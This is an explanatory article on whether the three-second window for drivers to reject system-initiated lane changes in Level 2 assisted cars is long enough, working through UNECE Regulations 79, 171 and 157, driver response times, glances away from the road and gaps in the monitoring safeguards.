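# How long drivers need to reject an automated manoeuvre, and whether a fixed three-second warning is enough

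## What a veto window is and which driving systems have one

A car is following a lorry on a motorway while its assistance system steers and keeps the distance. The system is about to overtake, although the driver has not asked it to, and it signals this with a chime, an arrow on the instrument panel and a flashing indicator. The car will pull out in a few seconds unless she rejects the manoeuvre first. She might do so because she has just seen a motorcycle coming up fast in the mirror, or because she would rather stay behind the lorry until her exit.

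The veto window is the time between the announcement of an automated manoeuvre and the last moment the driver can stop it from starting. People most often put it at three seconds.

### Level 2 and Level 3

Whether a car has a veto window depends on who is legally driving it. SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and the relevant boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. A Level 3 system drives the car by itself under set conditions, such as on a motorway in dry daylight. The driver need not watch the road but must take over when asked.

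The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes vehicle rules that apply in the EU, Japan and elsewhere, but not in the United States. Its *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) calls Level 2 systems Driver Control Assistance Systems (DCAS). Only a system at Level 3 or above may let the driver stop paying attention, because only such a system can handle every situation reasonably expected in the conditions it is designed for.

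A Level 2 car therefore needs to check that the driver is still supervising. It has a driver monitoring system, usually a cabin camera, that estimates where the driver is looking and whether her hands are on the wheel. If she looks away for too long, she gets an eyes-on request, which is a warning to look back at the road. A hands-on request is a warning to put her hands back on the wheel. If she ignores the warnings, the car eventually stops.

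Drivers can find it hard to tell a DCAS from a Level 3 system. Mütze (2024), in *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes*, compares a DCAS with the automated lane keeping system, a Level 3 system for motorways that Mercedes-Benz has used. Both control the car, scan the surroundings and react to events. He finds that the main difference is the role the rules impose on the driver.

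That role is also why the veto belongs to Level 2. Futurium's *Who Is in Control?*, a post on the European Commission's discussion forum for its AI Alliance, compares Levels 2 and 3 and treats the lane change as a small test case for human oversight of AI. The driver keeps a veto at Level 2, but at Level 3 the system may change lanes while the driver is reading, with no fixed warning beforehand, and has to cope if something goes wrong. A veto would make little sense at Level 3 because a driver who is allowed to ignore the road has no basis for objecting to a lane change.

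### Three ways a manoeuvre can begin

UNECE's *Proposal for the new 01 series of amendments* (2024) separates manoeuvres by who starts them. In a driver-initiated manoeuvre, the driver gives the command, typically with the indicator stalk, and the car carries it out. In a driver-confirmed manoeuvre, the system proposes an action and takes it only if the driver agrees. In a system-initiated manoeuvre, the only kind with a veto window, the system announces what it will do and does it unless the driver rejects it.

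Driver-confirmed and system-initiated lane changes can look much the same at first, because both start with a message from the car. They differ in what the car does if the driver doesn't respond in time. If the change needs her confirmation, the car stays behind the lorry ahead and she loses a little time, but if the change is system-initiated, the car overtakes even though she might have refused.

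Under the proposal, a system may begin a manoeuvre by itself only on a motorway or its slip roads, and only while hands-on requests are active. So the driver is meant to have her eyes on the road and her hands on the wheel. She is also meant to have "sufficient time to reject the manoeuvre".

The driver matters more to safety than the word "assistance" suggests. UNECE says that a system that starts its own manoeuvres should follow national traffic rules, but concedes that it may not be able to comply fully because the rules vary so much between countries. UNECE relies on the driver's continued involvement to make up for this. Drivers will therefore have to catch some of the system's mistakes, and the veto is their first chance to do so.

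Mütze, who works on automation for the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety organisation, thinks this arrangement is wrong because the driver stays responsible for a collision even though she did not make the manoeuvre. He wants regulators to prohibit system-initiated lane changes at Level 2 until scientists agree that they are safe, with an exception for emergency functions such as steering to the hard shoulder when a driver falls unconscious. He cites crash investigations and studies of distraction with existing systems.

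A driver's silence counts as consent to a manoeuvre only if the window gives her enough time to object. If she needs four seconds and the window lasts three, she has not consented by staying silent.

The rules are still changing. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), an entry in a database of vehicle regulations, lists the proposal as adopted. But in 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs, UNECE's World Forum voted to remove references to system-initiated manoeuvres from Regulation No. 171. The responsible task force had not yet proposed approving such manoeuvres, and the removal was meant to reduce the risk of misinterpretation. A UN regulation can exist in several series at once, so removing the references from one series does not necessarily withdraw permission given in another. In December 2025 the drafters were working on a further series, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 171* lists among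 their papers a proposal on reporting system-initiated manoeuvres that happen while the driver is disengaged. Buyers therefore can't assume that a "Level 2" car has a veto window, since it may change lanes only when the driver commands it or only after the driver confirms.

### How a veto differs from a take-over and an override

Most of what researchers know about drivers' response times in automated cars comes from studies of take-over requests, which differ from vetoes.

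A take-over request is a signal for the driver to resume driving. She has to get her hands and feet to the controls, work out what the traffic is doing, and then keep driving. Level 2 systems have a similar signal, the direct control alert, which is an instruction to resume at least the steering immediately. A veto requires much less of the driver, who only rejects one manoeuvre while the system keeps steering in the same lane.

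Take-over times are therefore an awkward stand-in for veto times. They could overstate the time a veto needs, because taking over involves more physical action and a Level 3 driver may have been watching a film when the signal came. But they could also understate it, because a driver doesn't have to decide whether to respond to a take-over request. Most announced lane changes will be acceptable, so the driver has to pick out the one that isn't, and take-over experiments may not measure the time that judgement takes.

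An override is different again. UNECE defines it as any action by which the driver temporarily intervenes in the assistance, using the brake, accelerator, transmission or steering. A driver may make the same steering movement to refuse a lane change before it begins or to fight one that is under way, but only the first is a veto. A veto keeps the car where it is, whereas a driver who steers against a lane change in progress has to bring the car back, perhaps while another driver is already closing the gap behind the lorry.

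That raises the question of when a lane change starts, and the answer is less obvious than it sounds. UNECE distinguishes two things:

- The lane change procedure is the whole sequence, from switching on the indicator to switching it off after the lane change.
- The lane change manoeuvre is the part of that sequence that starts when a front tyre touches the lane marking and ends when the rear wheels have crossed it.

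After the indicator comes on, the car drifts sideways within its own lane before it reaches the lane marking. The veto window could end when the car reaches the marking or when it first moves sideways. Futurium counts its three seconds up to the first sideways movement. This earlier end point is more cautious for judging whether drivers have enough time, because rejecting the manoeuvre any later means reversing a movement that has already begun.

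A driver who misses the window loses the easy way to reject the manoeuvre, but this does not in itself cause a crash. She can still override the system, which must itself aim not to hit anything it has detected.

### "A restricted time to veto"

The idea of a veto window is older than automated cars. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people supervise remotely controlled undersea vehicles and mechanical arms when a computer does part of the job. It introduced a ten-step scale from full human control to full computer control. Sheridan and two co-authors restated the scale in 2000, and at level 6 of that version the computer gives the human "a restricted time to veto" before it acts automatically.

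The neighbouring steps match the distinctions above quite well. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, which is a driver-confirmed manoeuvre. At level 7 it acts first and informs the human afterwards, which is closer to a lane change in a Level 3 car. (The two sets of levels are unrelated. SAE's levels describe who does the driving as a whole, while Sheridan's describe who settles a single decision, so a Level 2 car can contain a level 6 decision.)

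Level 6 gives the driver a "restricted" time to veto, but the length of that time is not defined. If the driver has a minute, level 6 is hardly different from asking permission. With only half a second, she learns of the lane change about when it happens, which is in effect level 7. The same three-second window in the same car could be level 6 for one driver and, in practice, level 7 for a slower one.

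Shneiderman (2020) objects to a single scale on which more automation means less human control. He treats automation and control as separate dimensions and argues that designers should aim for a lot of both. He also quotes Sheridan's surprise at how seriously people took the levels of automation. The veto window is a decent example in favour of Shneiderman's view, because lengthening it gives the driver more control without changing the automation.

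### What has to fit into the window

To refuse a lane change, the driver has to do four things, and they have to fit into the time available:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act ≤ veto window

Noticing lasts from the start of the announcement until the driver registers it. Understanding means working out what the car is about to do and gaining what researchers call situation awareness, which is knowing what is around the car, what it means and what is about to happen. Deciding means choosing whether to let the lane change go ahead or object. Acting includes moving to the button, stalk, pedal or wheel and any delay before the system registers the input.

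This is a simplification, because the steps can overlap. A driver who has been watching the motorcycle already understands most of the situation before the chime sounds, and may decide almost as soon as she notices it. A driver who was looking at the navigation screen has to take the steps more or less in order. Adding up the steps therefore works better for the second driver, and a minimum time has to be long enough for that driver.

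An average response time also doesn't show how many drivers need longer than the window allows. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90 drivers out of 100 need two seconds to refuse and the other ten need five. The average is 2.3 seconds, but one driver in ten cannot refuse within a three-second window. Real response times tend to be skewed in this way because there is a limit to how fast anyone can react, while slow responses have no comparable limit.

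For this reason a minimum should rest on a percentile. The 95th percentile is the time within which 95 per cent of responses are complete. The average reveals little about the slowest five per cent, and a safety rule is mostly about them. Most announcements need no refusal, so a late response does harm only when the driver should have stopped the lane change. Slow responses and lane changes that need stopping may well coincide, since a driver who isn't looking at the road is both slower to respond and less likely to know about the motorcycle.

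The average times for the four steps can be added to get the average total, but this generally doesn't work for 95th percentiles. In a hypothetical example, each step takes half a second on average and follows a normal distribution (a symmetrical bell curve) with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.2 seconds. The 95th percentile of each step is then about 0.83 seconds, and four of those add up to 3.3 seconds. But if the steps vary independently, a driver who is slow at one will often be quicker at another, and the 95th percentile of the total is only about 2.7 seconds. The choice of method therefore determines whether the slow driver fits within a three-second window. If the same people tend to be slow at every step, as one might expect with distraction or age, the 95th percentile of the total moves back up towards 3.3 seconds. Measurements of whole responses, where they exist,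 are therefore more useful than sums of separate steps.

The Futurium post questions whether a static three-second window is enough for elderly or distracted drivers, and asks whether the window should "stretch with speed or vulnerable-driver profiles". It takes the three seconds from Regulation No. 171 and offers no measurements of its own. Age and distraction can lengthen any of the steps on the left of the inequality. Speed is harder to place, because three seconds last as long at 130 km/h as at 60, although more can happen in that time at the higher speed.

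Few experiments have tested vetoes directly, by announcing a lane change and timing how long drivers take to refuse it. Most of the evidence comes from take-over requests and ordinary driving, and it is more relevant to some of the four steps than to others.

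## What the regulations require and where three seconds comes from

The three-second figure probably comes from a rule about lane changes that the driver asks for. The October 2018 version of UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 79*, which covers steering equipment, allowed a car to steer itself into the next lane once the driver had switched on the indicator. The lane change manoeuvre could start only between 3.0 and 5.0 seconds after that. UNECE has since amended the regulation.

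### A delay after the driver's own command

Suppose the driver behind the lorry has such a car and flicks the indicator stalk. For the first second, the car must not move sideways. It may then move towards the line, but it must approach and cross the line in one continuous movement. A front tyre may touch the line no sooner than three seconds after she signals. If neither has touched it within five seconds, the system must cancel the manoeuvre, and she must request it again.

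She can also cancel the lane change at any time before the tyre reaches the line, by switching off the indicator or overriding the system with the steering wheel. UNECE caps the force she needs to override the steering at 50 newtons, about what it takes to lift a five-kilogram bag. The system must also cancel the lane change if it detects that she isn't holding the wheel when the manoeuvre is due to start.

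UNECE gives no reason for the three seconds in the regulation, but the driver has just ordered the lane change, so she hardly needs three seconds' notice of it. The people around her do, such as a motorcyclist coming up behind who has only the indicator to go by. The five-second limit probably exists because the driver checked her mirrors when she gave the command, and that check becomes less reliable the longer the car waits.

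A driver who requests a lane change has at least three seconds to change her mind, but changing her mind is much easier than rejecting a manoeuvre the car has initiated. She already knows that the car will change lanes and in which direction, and she has presumably looked at the traffic. If the car initiates the lane change, the driver has to find all of this out after the announcement, so three seconds could be too short even if it is plenty for a driver who requested the change.

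### The proposals for seven seconds

Industry groups have tried to extend the five-second limit to seven. In January 2019, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2019), OICA and CLEPA, which represent car makers and parts suppliers, proposed a version of the function in which the driver acts twice, with the second action required within seven seconds. The Netherlands disagreed because the existing one-step version allowed only five. France supported the proposal and was flexible about the time limit. Germany asked whether one car could have both versions and how they would work together. GRVA, the UNECE working party on automated vehicles, asked OICA to address these points, and later papers replaced the proposal.

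AVERE, an association that promotes electric vehicles, tried again in 2021, proposing that cars be allowed to wait up to seven seconds after the driver's command before starting the manoeuvre. According to the record of the discussion on GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom, the European Commission, Japan, France and OICA supported the change, although France pointed out that the drawing didn't match the text. South Korea preferred an even longer time. The Netherlands opposed the change for reasons it had given in September 2020, and Norway also opposed it, questioning the benefit of extending the limits. After AVERE answered questions, the Netherlands, Sweden, Germany and Finland still had reservations but agreed to discuss the proposal further in a task force. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2021) lists a paper from May of that year with additional justifications.

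The delegates were arguing about how long a car may wait after the driver has told it to go, not about how long drivers should have to object. A longer limit mostly helps in dense traffic, where the car could keep indicating until a gap opens. It also means that other drivers watch an indicator for longer without knowing when the car will move. Giving drivers longer to object would have the same drawback if the indicator flashed throughout, but not if the car alerted its own driver first and switched on the indicator later.

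### How Regulation No. 171 came to allow announced lane changes

Under the 2018 text of Regulation No. 79, the car could change lanes only after the driver's command. The 01 series of amendments to Regulation No. 171 introduced system-initiated lane changes. GlobalAutoRegs (2024) summarises their purpose as allowing system-initiated manoeuvres, letting the car skip hands-on requests, or both. The United Nations (2025) notified governments that no country applying the regulation had objected within six months, so the amendments became binding on those countries on 26 September 2025.

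The vote to remove references to system-initiated manoeuvres concerned the original version of Regulation No. 171. So a manufacturer that wants its cars to start lane changes by themselves needs an approval under the 01 series or a later one. GlobalAutoRegs reports that 41 of the 61 parties applying the regulation were present for the vote and that all 41 voted in favour.

UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 171 de las Naciones Unidas* (2025), the EU's Spanish edition, states on its first page that the approved text of the 01 series is the December 2024 proposal with a change made at the World Forum's March 2025 session. GlobalAutoRegs lists an adopted amendment to the proposal, WP.29-195-05, dated 3 February 2025. The difference between the proposal and the amended text matters for the three-second figure.

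### Three seconds for other road users

The UNECE proposal does not specify how many seconds a driver must have to reject a manoeuvre. Paragraph 5.3.7.2.4.1 requires a design that gives the driver "sufficient time to reject the manoeuvre" and an easily accessible way to do so. Under paragraph 5.5.4.1.9.2, the system should aim to inform the driver early enough to understand both the manoeuvre and the traffic. How early depends on the complexity of the manoeuvre and the number of other road users present. The notice may be shorter if a collision is imminent or if the message would clash with information about a manoeuvre already under way.

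The three seconds come from paragraph 6.2.7, which requires the car to indicate the lane change procedure to other road users, not the driver, for at least three seconds before the lane change manoeuvre starts. The car may indicate for less time if national traffic rules allow it and other road users still get sufficient notice.

Futurium's post on the AI Alliance forum cites a different source, paragraph 6.2.9.2, for a three-second warning to the driver. In the proposal, that paragraph extends the rules for driver-confirmed lane changes to system-initiated ones and requires the system to aim to stay out of restricted lanes such as bus lanes. It does not contain a three-second warning.

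But the proposal predates the amendment, which may have added a driver warning to paragraph 6.2.9.2, so the post could still be right that three seconds is a legal minimum for the driver. If the amendment added no such warning, the post has mistaken a rule about the indicator for a rule about the veto. The proposal supports only the indicator rule, so "at least three seconds to object" remains unconfirmed as law without the amended paragraph.

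Under the proposal, the manufacturer effectively chooses how long the driver has to reject a manoeuvre. It must explain when the car will inform the driver and how this timing ensures an appropriate response. The type approval authority, the national body that approves vehicle models for sale, then decides whether the time is enough. Two models could be approved with different time limits, and a buyer might not learn either figure.

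The wording makes the requirement softer still. UNECE uses three formulas in the regulation:

- "Shall" is for something the system must always do, including in every relevant test.
- "Shall aim to" is for something it should generally do, although circumstances may prevent it.
- "Shall be designed to" is for something that an authority can check more easily by examining the design than by testing the car.

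The regulations use "shall be designed to" for the driver's time to reject a manoeuvre and "shall aim to" for the notice she gets. An authority could therefore accept a well-argued document about driver response times even if nobody had timed drivers in the car. Its decision would then depend heavily on the research the manufacturer cites, most of which was not about drivers rejecting manoeuvres.

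The same UNECE text does set specific times elsewhere. A driver who has looked away must look back for at least 200 milliseconds before she counts as attentive again. If the car allows hands-off driving, the manufacturer must give her at least one second to take hold of the wheel after a direct control alert, unless it can show that the car stays controllable in some other way. One second can't serve as a minimum for the veto, because a driver responding to that alert is reacting to an urgent instruction and doesn't have to decide whether to obey.

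### Why three seconds before the line is less than three seconds before the car moves

The three seconds in the indicator rule run until the lane change manoeuvre starts, which is after the vehicle first moves sideways. More than half of that time can pass between the first sideways movement and the start of the manoeuvre.

Take a lane 3.5 metres wide and a car 1.8 metres wide, driving in the middle. There are 0.85 metres between its tyres and the line on either side. Suppose that it moves sideways with a constant acceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared, which is gentle. The time it takes to cover a distance from a standing start, sideways in this case, is

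time = √(2 × distance ÷ acceleration)

so the drift takes √(2 × 0.85 ÷ 0.5), or about 1.8 seconds. If the indicator came on three seconds before the tyre reached the line, only about 1.2 seconds passed before the car began to move sideways.

This calculation uses the definition in Regulation No. 79, under which the manoeuvre starts when the tyre touches the inside edge of the marking. Under Regulation No. 171, it starts when the tyre crosses the outside edge, presumably the far side of the line. UNECE kept that definition in the 01 series. If the line is 15 centimetres wide, the tyre has to travel one metre, so the drift takes two seconds and leaves one second.

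The result depends on how briskly the car moves:

| Sideways acceleration | Drift to near edge (0.85 m) | Left of three seconds | Drift to far edge (1.00 m) | Left of three seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s² | 2.6 s | 0.4 s | 2.8 s | 0.2 s |
| 0.5 m/s² | 1.8 s | 1.2 s | 2.0 s | 1.0 s |
| 1.0 m/s² | 1.3 s | 1.7 s | 1.4 s | 1.6 s |
| 1.5 m/s² | 1.1 s | 1.9 s | 1.2 s | 1.8 s |

The last row uses the highest sideways acceleration that UNECE wants systems to stay within during the manoeuvre, excluding any caused by a bend in the road. A car that moves over more gently gives its driver less time before the drift begins. It takes longer to reach the line, so if the indicator comes on at the legal minimum, the drift has to start sooner afterwards. A real car won't hold its acceleration constant and may not start from the middle of the lane, so the figures are only a guide.

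Regulation No. 79 dealt with part of this problem by keeping the car from moving sideways for the first second. The proposal for the 01 series has no similar delay.

A driver may get more than a second. The car has to show her a visual message about the intended manoeuvre, and the indicator doesn't count as that message. A manufacturer can show the message well before the indicator comes on. In the example, the car drifts for two seconds before the tyre crosses the line, so the message would have to appear five seconds before the crossing to give her three seconds before any sideways movement.

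A driver who misses the message has less time to react. Unless the system has assessed that she saw the message, it must announce the start of the lane change procedure in a second way, such as a sound or a vibration. The procedure starts when the indicator comes on, so the chime may come only then. If she is looking at the navigation screen, the chime is her first notice, and in the example she has about one second before the car starts to drift. She can still stop it from crossing the line after that.

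The regulation doesn't specify whether the driver's time to reject ends when the car first moves sideways or when it reaches the lane line. UNECE defines a manoeuvre in general as a change in the car's path that takes it at least partly out of its lane, and a manufacturer could read that either way. In the example, counting up to the line makes the time to reject up to two seconds longer for the same car. Anyone comparing two models would need to know which moment each manufacturer had used.

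### What else must be true before the car may start

The proposal contains several safeguards besides the time to object. Some of them do more for a distracted driver than an extra second would, because they stop the lane change without requiring her to do anything. Besides the limits to motorways and to driving with hands-on requests active, UNECE sets these conditions for a system-initiated manoeuvre:

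- The system must not have given an eyes-on request in the seven seconds before the manoeuvre starts, and it must not be warning the driver about inattention at that moment.
- It must have detected that she looked where the manoeuvre requires, within "an appropriate period" before the start.
- It must not have detected that she is disengaged. Outside hands-off mode, this includes having her hands off the wheel.
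- It needs a justifiable reason, such as following the route or the flow of traffic, and that reason must still exist when the car moves.
- It must find the target lane clear, and must not cross a line that the car isn't allowed to cross.
- If she rejects the manoeuvre, it must not start the same one again unless circumstances change or a collision is imminent.

The seven seconds on this list are a recovery period, unrelated to the seven seconds in the dispute over Regulation No. 79. If a driver has just needed an eyes-on request, which is a reminder to look at the road, the car must wait at least seven seconds before starting a lane change by itself. But a driver can look away for several seconds without triggering a request, and then the rule doesn't help her.

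The gaze condition could cover that gap. For a move to the left, "appropriate" would presumably include the left mirror, so a driver who had been looking at her phone would not meet the condition. UNECE is stricter when the system starts the lane change itself, which it must not do without the appropriate glance. If the driver has confirmed the change, the system need only aim not to start without one. How well this works will depend on the "appropriate period", which the manufacturer can define. If a mirror glance from five seconds ago is enough, the motorcycle may not have been in the mirror when she looked.

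A camera also can't check whether the driver understood what she saw. UNECE acknowledges in its introduction that driver monitoring systems detect physical signs of disengagement and cannot directly assess whether a driver is mentally engaged. A driver who looks at the mirror out of habit can satisfy the rule without noticing what is in it.

Drivers must also confirm periodically that they have read the information about the system. The car must prompt them at least once a month while it is stopped, or every three months if it can tell its users apart. This may help drivers learn that the system treats no response as consent, which is easy to miss if their previous car always required confirmation. But people are used to accepting terms they haven't read, and UNECE concedes it cannot guarantee that drivers understand the material.

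### Ten seconds at Level 3

For Level 3 cars, UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping systems normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond to a take-over request before the car begins to bring itself to a stop. The car can begin stopping sooner if there is a severe fault.

Ten seconds is not a suitable minimum for a veto, because taking over the driving is a bigger task than refusing one manoeuvre. The consequences of doing nothing also differ, since a Level 3 car eventually stops if the driver doesn't respond, whereas a Level 2 car changes lanes.

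The comparison shows how much Regulation No. 171 relies on the driver being attentive. A few seconds may well be enough for an attentive driver, but one whose attention has drifted is in roughly the same position as the Level 3 driver and doesn't get the ten seconds that driver is given.

### What the next amendments change

In January 2026, GRVA adopted a draft 02 series of amendments and sent it to the World Forum for a vote in June. The draft tightens the provisions on driver monitoring and extends what cars may do in hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* includes the records of both GRVA meetings where delegates discussed the new amendments.

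Norway welcomed the first part and had reservations about the second, because the extensions might bring Level 2 systems too close to automated driving. A short veto window is acceptable because the driver is able to supervise the car, but she gets less practice at supervising as the car does more by itself. Norway didn't propose a number of seconds, and a longer window wouldn't fully answer its concern.

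China was developing its own national standard and watching Regulation No. 171 closely. It asked why UNECE amended the regulation so often and whether there was evidence that the earlier series was safe enough. It also asked whether anyone had done evaluations or surveys before adopting the changes, and Norway raised a similar question. The chair of the task force replied that each new series added uses for the systems and was not meant to fix safety deficiencies in the previous one. The chair of GRVA said that the regulation was expected to improve safety and that data from all delegations would be welcome. The record mentions no study in reply to China's question. This suggests that the drafters were extending the rules faster than they were collecting evidence about them, though it doesn't show that the systems are unsafe.

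The 01 series became binding about six months after the United Nations notified governments of it in March 2025. On that timetable, a text that passed in June 2026 would take effect around the end of 2026. Until then, the 01 series is the latest version that can be in force.

GRVA is also changing the 01 series. In May 2026 it sent a supplement for a vote in November. The proposal for the 01 series prohibits starting a manoeuvre while the driver is disengaged, but sets no minimum duration for the disengagement. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, one change in the supplement would apply this rule only when the driver has been disengaged for more than two seconds.

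The change probably makes sense as a way to stop a brief glance at the speedometer from cancelling a lane change. But two seconds is long compared with the times in the table above. A driver could look down half a second before the chime and still be looking down one second after it, when the car begins to drift. She would have been disengaged for only 1.5 seconds, so this rule would not stop the car. The gaze condition might stop it, if the manufacturer has defined that condition strictly enough.

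The same supplement would allow hands-off driving on "highway-like" roads. These have at least two lanes, a speed limit of 80 km/h or more, a barrier or other physical separation between directions, and no level crossings, pedestrian crossings or junctions at road level. At the May meeting, according to GlobalAutoRegs, China said the concept didn't fit its road classification, and Norway asked about the safety benefits. France said the concept was intended only for the 02 series, but the supplement to the 01 series that GRVA adopted includes it.

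### Tesla's approval in Europe

The Netherlands approved Tesla's driver assistance system in April 2026, and other European countries may recognise that approval. An EU committee is due to discuss the system on 15 December.

If an approval under Regulation No. 171 covers system-initiated lane changes, the approving authority has to decide what "sufficient time" means for that car. Other authorities would want to know when the manufacturer started and stopped counting, and how it knows that drivers can respond in that time. The time would be hardest to justify for a driver who heard the chime but had not seen the message, because she would first have to notice that something had been announced.

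## Noticing the announcement: signals, glances away and distraction

How long a driver takes to notice an announcement depends on the kind of signal and on what she is doing when it comes. If she is typing a destination into the navigation screen when the car displays a message on the instrument panel that it will overtake the lorry, she may not see the message, or begin the first of the four steps, until she looks back at the panel, but she can hear a chime wherever she is looking.

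### Lights, sounds and vibrations

UNECE lets manufacturers use visual, audible or haptic signals (ones the driver feels, such as a vibration in the seat), or a combination, as long as they are clear and timely. A visual message can convey the most information, including which way the car will move, but only if the driver looks at it. She can hear a chime without looking, but music and conversation can make it harder to hear, and a chime alone doesn't indicate what the car is about to do. She can feel a vibrating steering wheel only if her hands are on it.

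Manufacturers can make a visual signal harder to miss by flashing a light. A driver may notice a flash from the corner of her eye, but she has to look straight at text to read it. The University of Leeds' *ADAS user attentiveness report*, written for the UK's Department for Transport, shows a Cadillac LED strip that flashes red and a Tesla centre console that flashes blue to warn drivers. These are warnings, though, and a manufacturer may not want to flash red lights at drivers every time the car overtakes a lorry.

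UNECE's warning rules suggest that it doesn't rely on a visual message alone to reach a distracted driver. An eyes-on request must add a sound or vibration to the visual message unless the car can confirm that the driver has seen it. A direct control alert must always use at least two kinds of signal. A hands-on request may begin as a visual message, but the car must add a sound or vibration at most ten seconds later if the driver doesn't respond.

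The requirement for a second signal when the car starts a lane change by itself has the same exception as the one for eyes-on requests. That exception does not apply when the car calls a lane change off, which it must always announce with a visual signal combined with a sound or vibration. The car is therefore allowed to use fewer signals to announce a lane change than to announce that it has called one off.

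The exception also depends on what counts as seeing the message. A camera may be able to detect that the driver was looking at the instrument panel, but she could have been reading the speedometer. UNECE doesn't specify how long she must look at the message, or how the car should distinguish looking at it from looking at whatever is displayed next to it.

The driver may hear the chime without recognising it. Under the same proposal, the car must also give a sound or vibration when the speed limit changes, which can happen every few minutes on a motorway with variable limits. If the two chimes are similar, she may mistake the lane change chime for the speed limit one. She can switch off the speed limit signal permanently, which would make the remaining chimes easier to tell apart. When several messages are due at once, the car must give priority to the most urgent, so she may also have to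 divide her attention between a lane change announcement and a warning.

*Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, a review published by the UK government, covers 59 academic studies of Level 2 cars from 2017 onwards. Its recommendations include feedback that uses more than one sense. This supports the second signal only in general terms, and the reviewers urge caution about applying Level 2 research to system-initiated manoeuvres. Setting a minimum veto window would require data on how much later the slowest distracted drivers notice a text message than a chime.

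### A message missed in one glance

Above 10 km/h, the car must give an eyes-on request once the driver has looked away for five seconds. Mütze says this is 2.5 times as long as is considered safe, which implies a safe limit of two seconds.

A three-second message can begin and end within one five-second glance. Suppose the car displays its message three seconds before it starts to drift sideways. The driver turned to the navigation screen one second before the message appeared, and she looks back four seconds after it appeared. She has missed the whole veto window, and the car did not have to prompt her to look up until five seconds into her glance, when she looked back anyway.

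How likely is this? If the message is equally likely to appear at any point during her glance, and there is no chime, the chance that she misses the whole window is

chance = (length of glance − length of window) ÷ length of glance

A driver who glances away for five seconds will miss all of a three-second window if it opens in the first two seconds of the glance, or 40 per cent of that time. If the glance is shorter than the window, she can't miss all of it, but she still loses the part that passes before she looks back.

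| Length of glance | Chance of missing all three seconds | Average time left when she looks back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0% | 2.5 s |
| 2 s | 0% | 2.0 s |
| 3 s | 0% | 1.5 s |
| 4 s | 25% | 1.1 s |
| 5 s | 40% | 0.9 s |

The last column counts a window that the driver misses completely as zero. It also assumes she sees the message as soon as she looks back, which is optimistic, since she will probably look at the road first. In the time left, she has to understand the message, decide and act.

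Long glances away from the road matter more than their frequency alone would imply, because they last longer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a driver makes nine one-second glances for every five-second one. Only a tenth of her glances are long, but they take up five of every 14 seconds she spends looking away. A message that appears while she is looking away therefore has a 36 per cent chance of falling in a long glance. Her average glance lasts only 1.4 seconds, so a study that reports only average glance lengths would hide the long glances, which matter most for the veto window.

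The limit on looking away is tighter in hands-off mode, when the car doesn't ask the driver to hold the wheel. It is five seconds up to 60 km/h, then falls steadily to about 4.1 seconds at 100 km/h and 3.5 seconds at 130 km/h. Under the 01 series, a car may not start lane changes by itself in that mode, so the looser five-second limit applies whenever the car can start one. UNECE presumably allows longer glances when drivers are holding the wheel because they can steer sooner, but holding the wheel doesn't help them see a message.

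### Whether the safeguards stop the car

The chime is the first safeguard, but it may sound only when the indicator comes on. This can leave a driver who is looking at the navigation screen with only one second before the car starts to drift. If the manufacturer sounded the chime with the message, that driver would have all three seconds.

The second safeguard bans the car from starting a manoeuvre while it detects that the driver is disengaged. In UNECE's proposal, she counts as visually disengaged as soon as she looks away from everything relevant to driving. The five seconds only determine when the car must warn her, and it may not change lanes in the meantime. In the example, she is still looking at the navigation screen three seconds after the message, so the car should stay in its lane.

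The ban applies here only if the manoeuvre "starts" when the car first moves sideways. The manufacturer might instead count from the moment the tyre crosses the line, two seconds later. By then the driver has looked back at the road and the ban no longer applies, so the car could have drifted towards the line while she was looking at the screen.

The ban also depends on how quickly the camera detects a disengaged driver. The rules on visual monitoring define disengagement but don't set a time limit for detecting it. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the supplement that would add the two-second threshold would also apply the ban to a driver who is "deemed" to be disengaged, rather than "detected" to be. The new word seems to tie the ban to the regulation's definition of disengagement. Under the old wording, a car with a slow camera could arguably comply because it hadn't yet detected the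 disengagement.

Mütze also treats two seconds as the safe limit, so the supplement looks less lax by that standard. The supplement would still stop the car in the example, because the driver has been looking away for four seconds when the drift is due to begin.

Neither version helps a driver who looks up just before the deadline. Suppose she looks away half a second before the message and looks back three seconds later. She needs to watch the road for only 200 milliseconds to count as attentive again, so the car may start to drift half a second after she looks up. She didn't look away long enough to trigger an eyes-on request, so the seven-second recovery period doesn't apply. The car might still have to wait if she hasn't looked in the right mirror. Otherwise she has half a second to refuse, so she is less protected than if she had kept looking at the screen.

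Several short glances can have the same effect. Under the two-second rule, a driver could look away for 1.9 seconds, look at the road for 0.2 seconds and look away again for the last 0.9 seconds of the three-second window. UNECE requires the system to deal with repeated short glances but lets the manufacturer decide how. The system might, for instance, make the driver look at the road for longer before it counts her as attentive. The rule is stricter after an eyes-on request. If the driver looks back and then, within two seconds, starts looking away again for at least a second, the system must immediately issue another request.

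The announcement will often appear on the instrument panel, but the proposal for the 01 series doesn't count the panel as relevant to driving when the system assesses where the driver is looking. Taken literally, this means that a driver who is still reading the announcement when the manoeuvre is due to start is disengaged, and the car must not begin the manoeuvre. GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the supplement mentions a three-second limit for the dashboard, which presumably means that looking at it can count as part of driving for that long. This would let drivers read the announcement without being classed as disengaged, but they could then spend an entire three-second window reading about the lane change without checking the mirror.

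A simpler and probably better safeguard is to bar the system from taking the car out of its lane while it temporarily can't tell whether the driver is looking at the road. If the camera is blocked or dazzled, the driver misses only an overtaking manoeuvre.

The later warnings come too late to help a driver who has only three seconds to reject a manoeuvre. If she ignores the eyes-on request, the car must make it more insistent within three seconds, and within another five it must tell her to take over the steering. By then she may have looked away for 13 seconds. She does have a reason to respond sooner next time, because the system must switch itself off for at least half an hour if she lets too many warnings escalate. But a driver who always looks up after 4.9 seconds may never get a warning, unless the manufacturer's rule on repeated glances triggers one.

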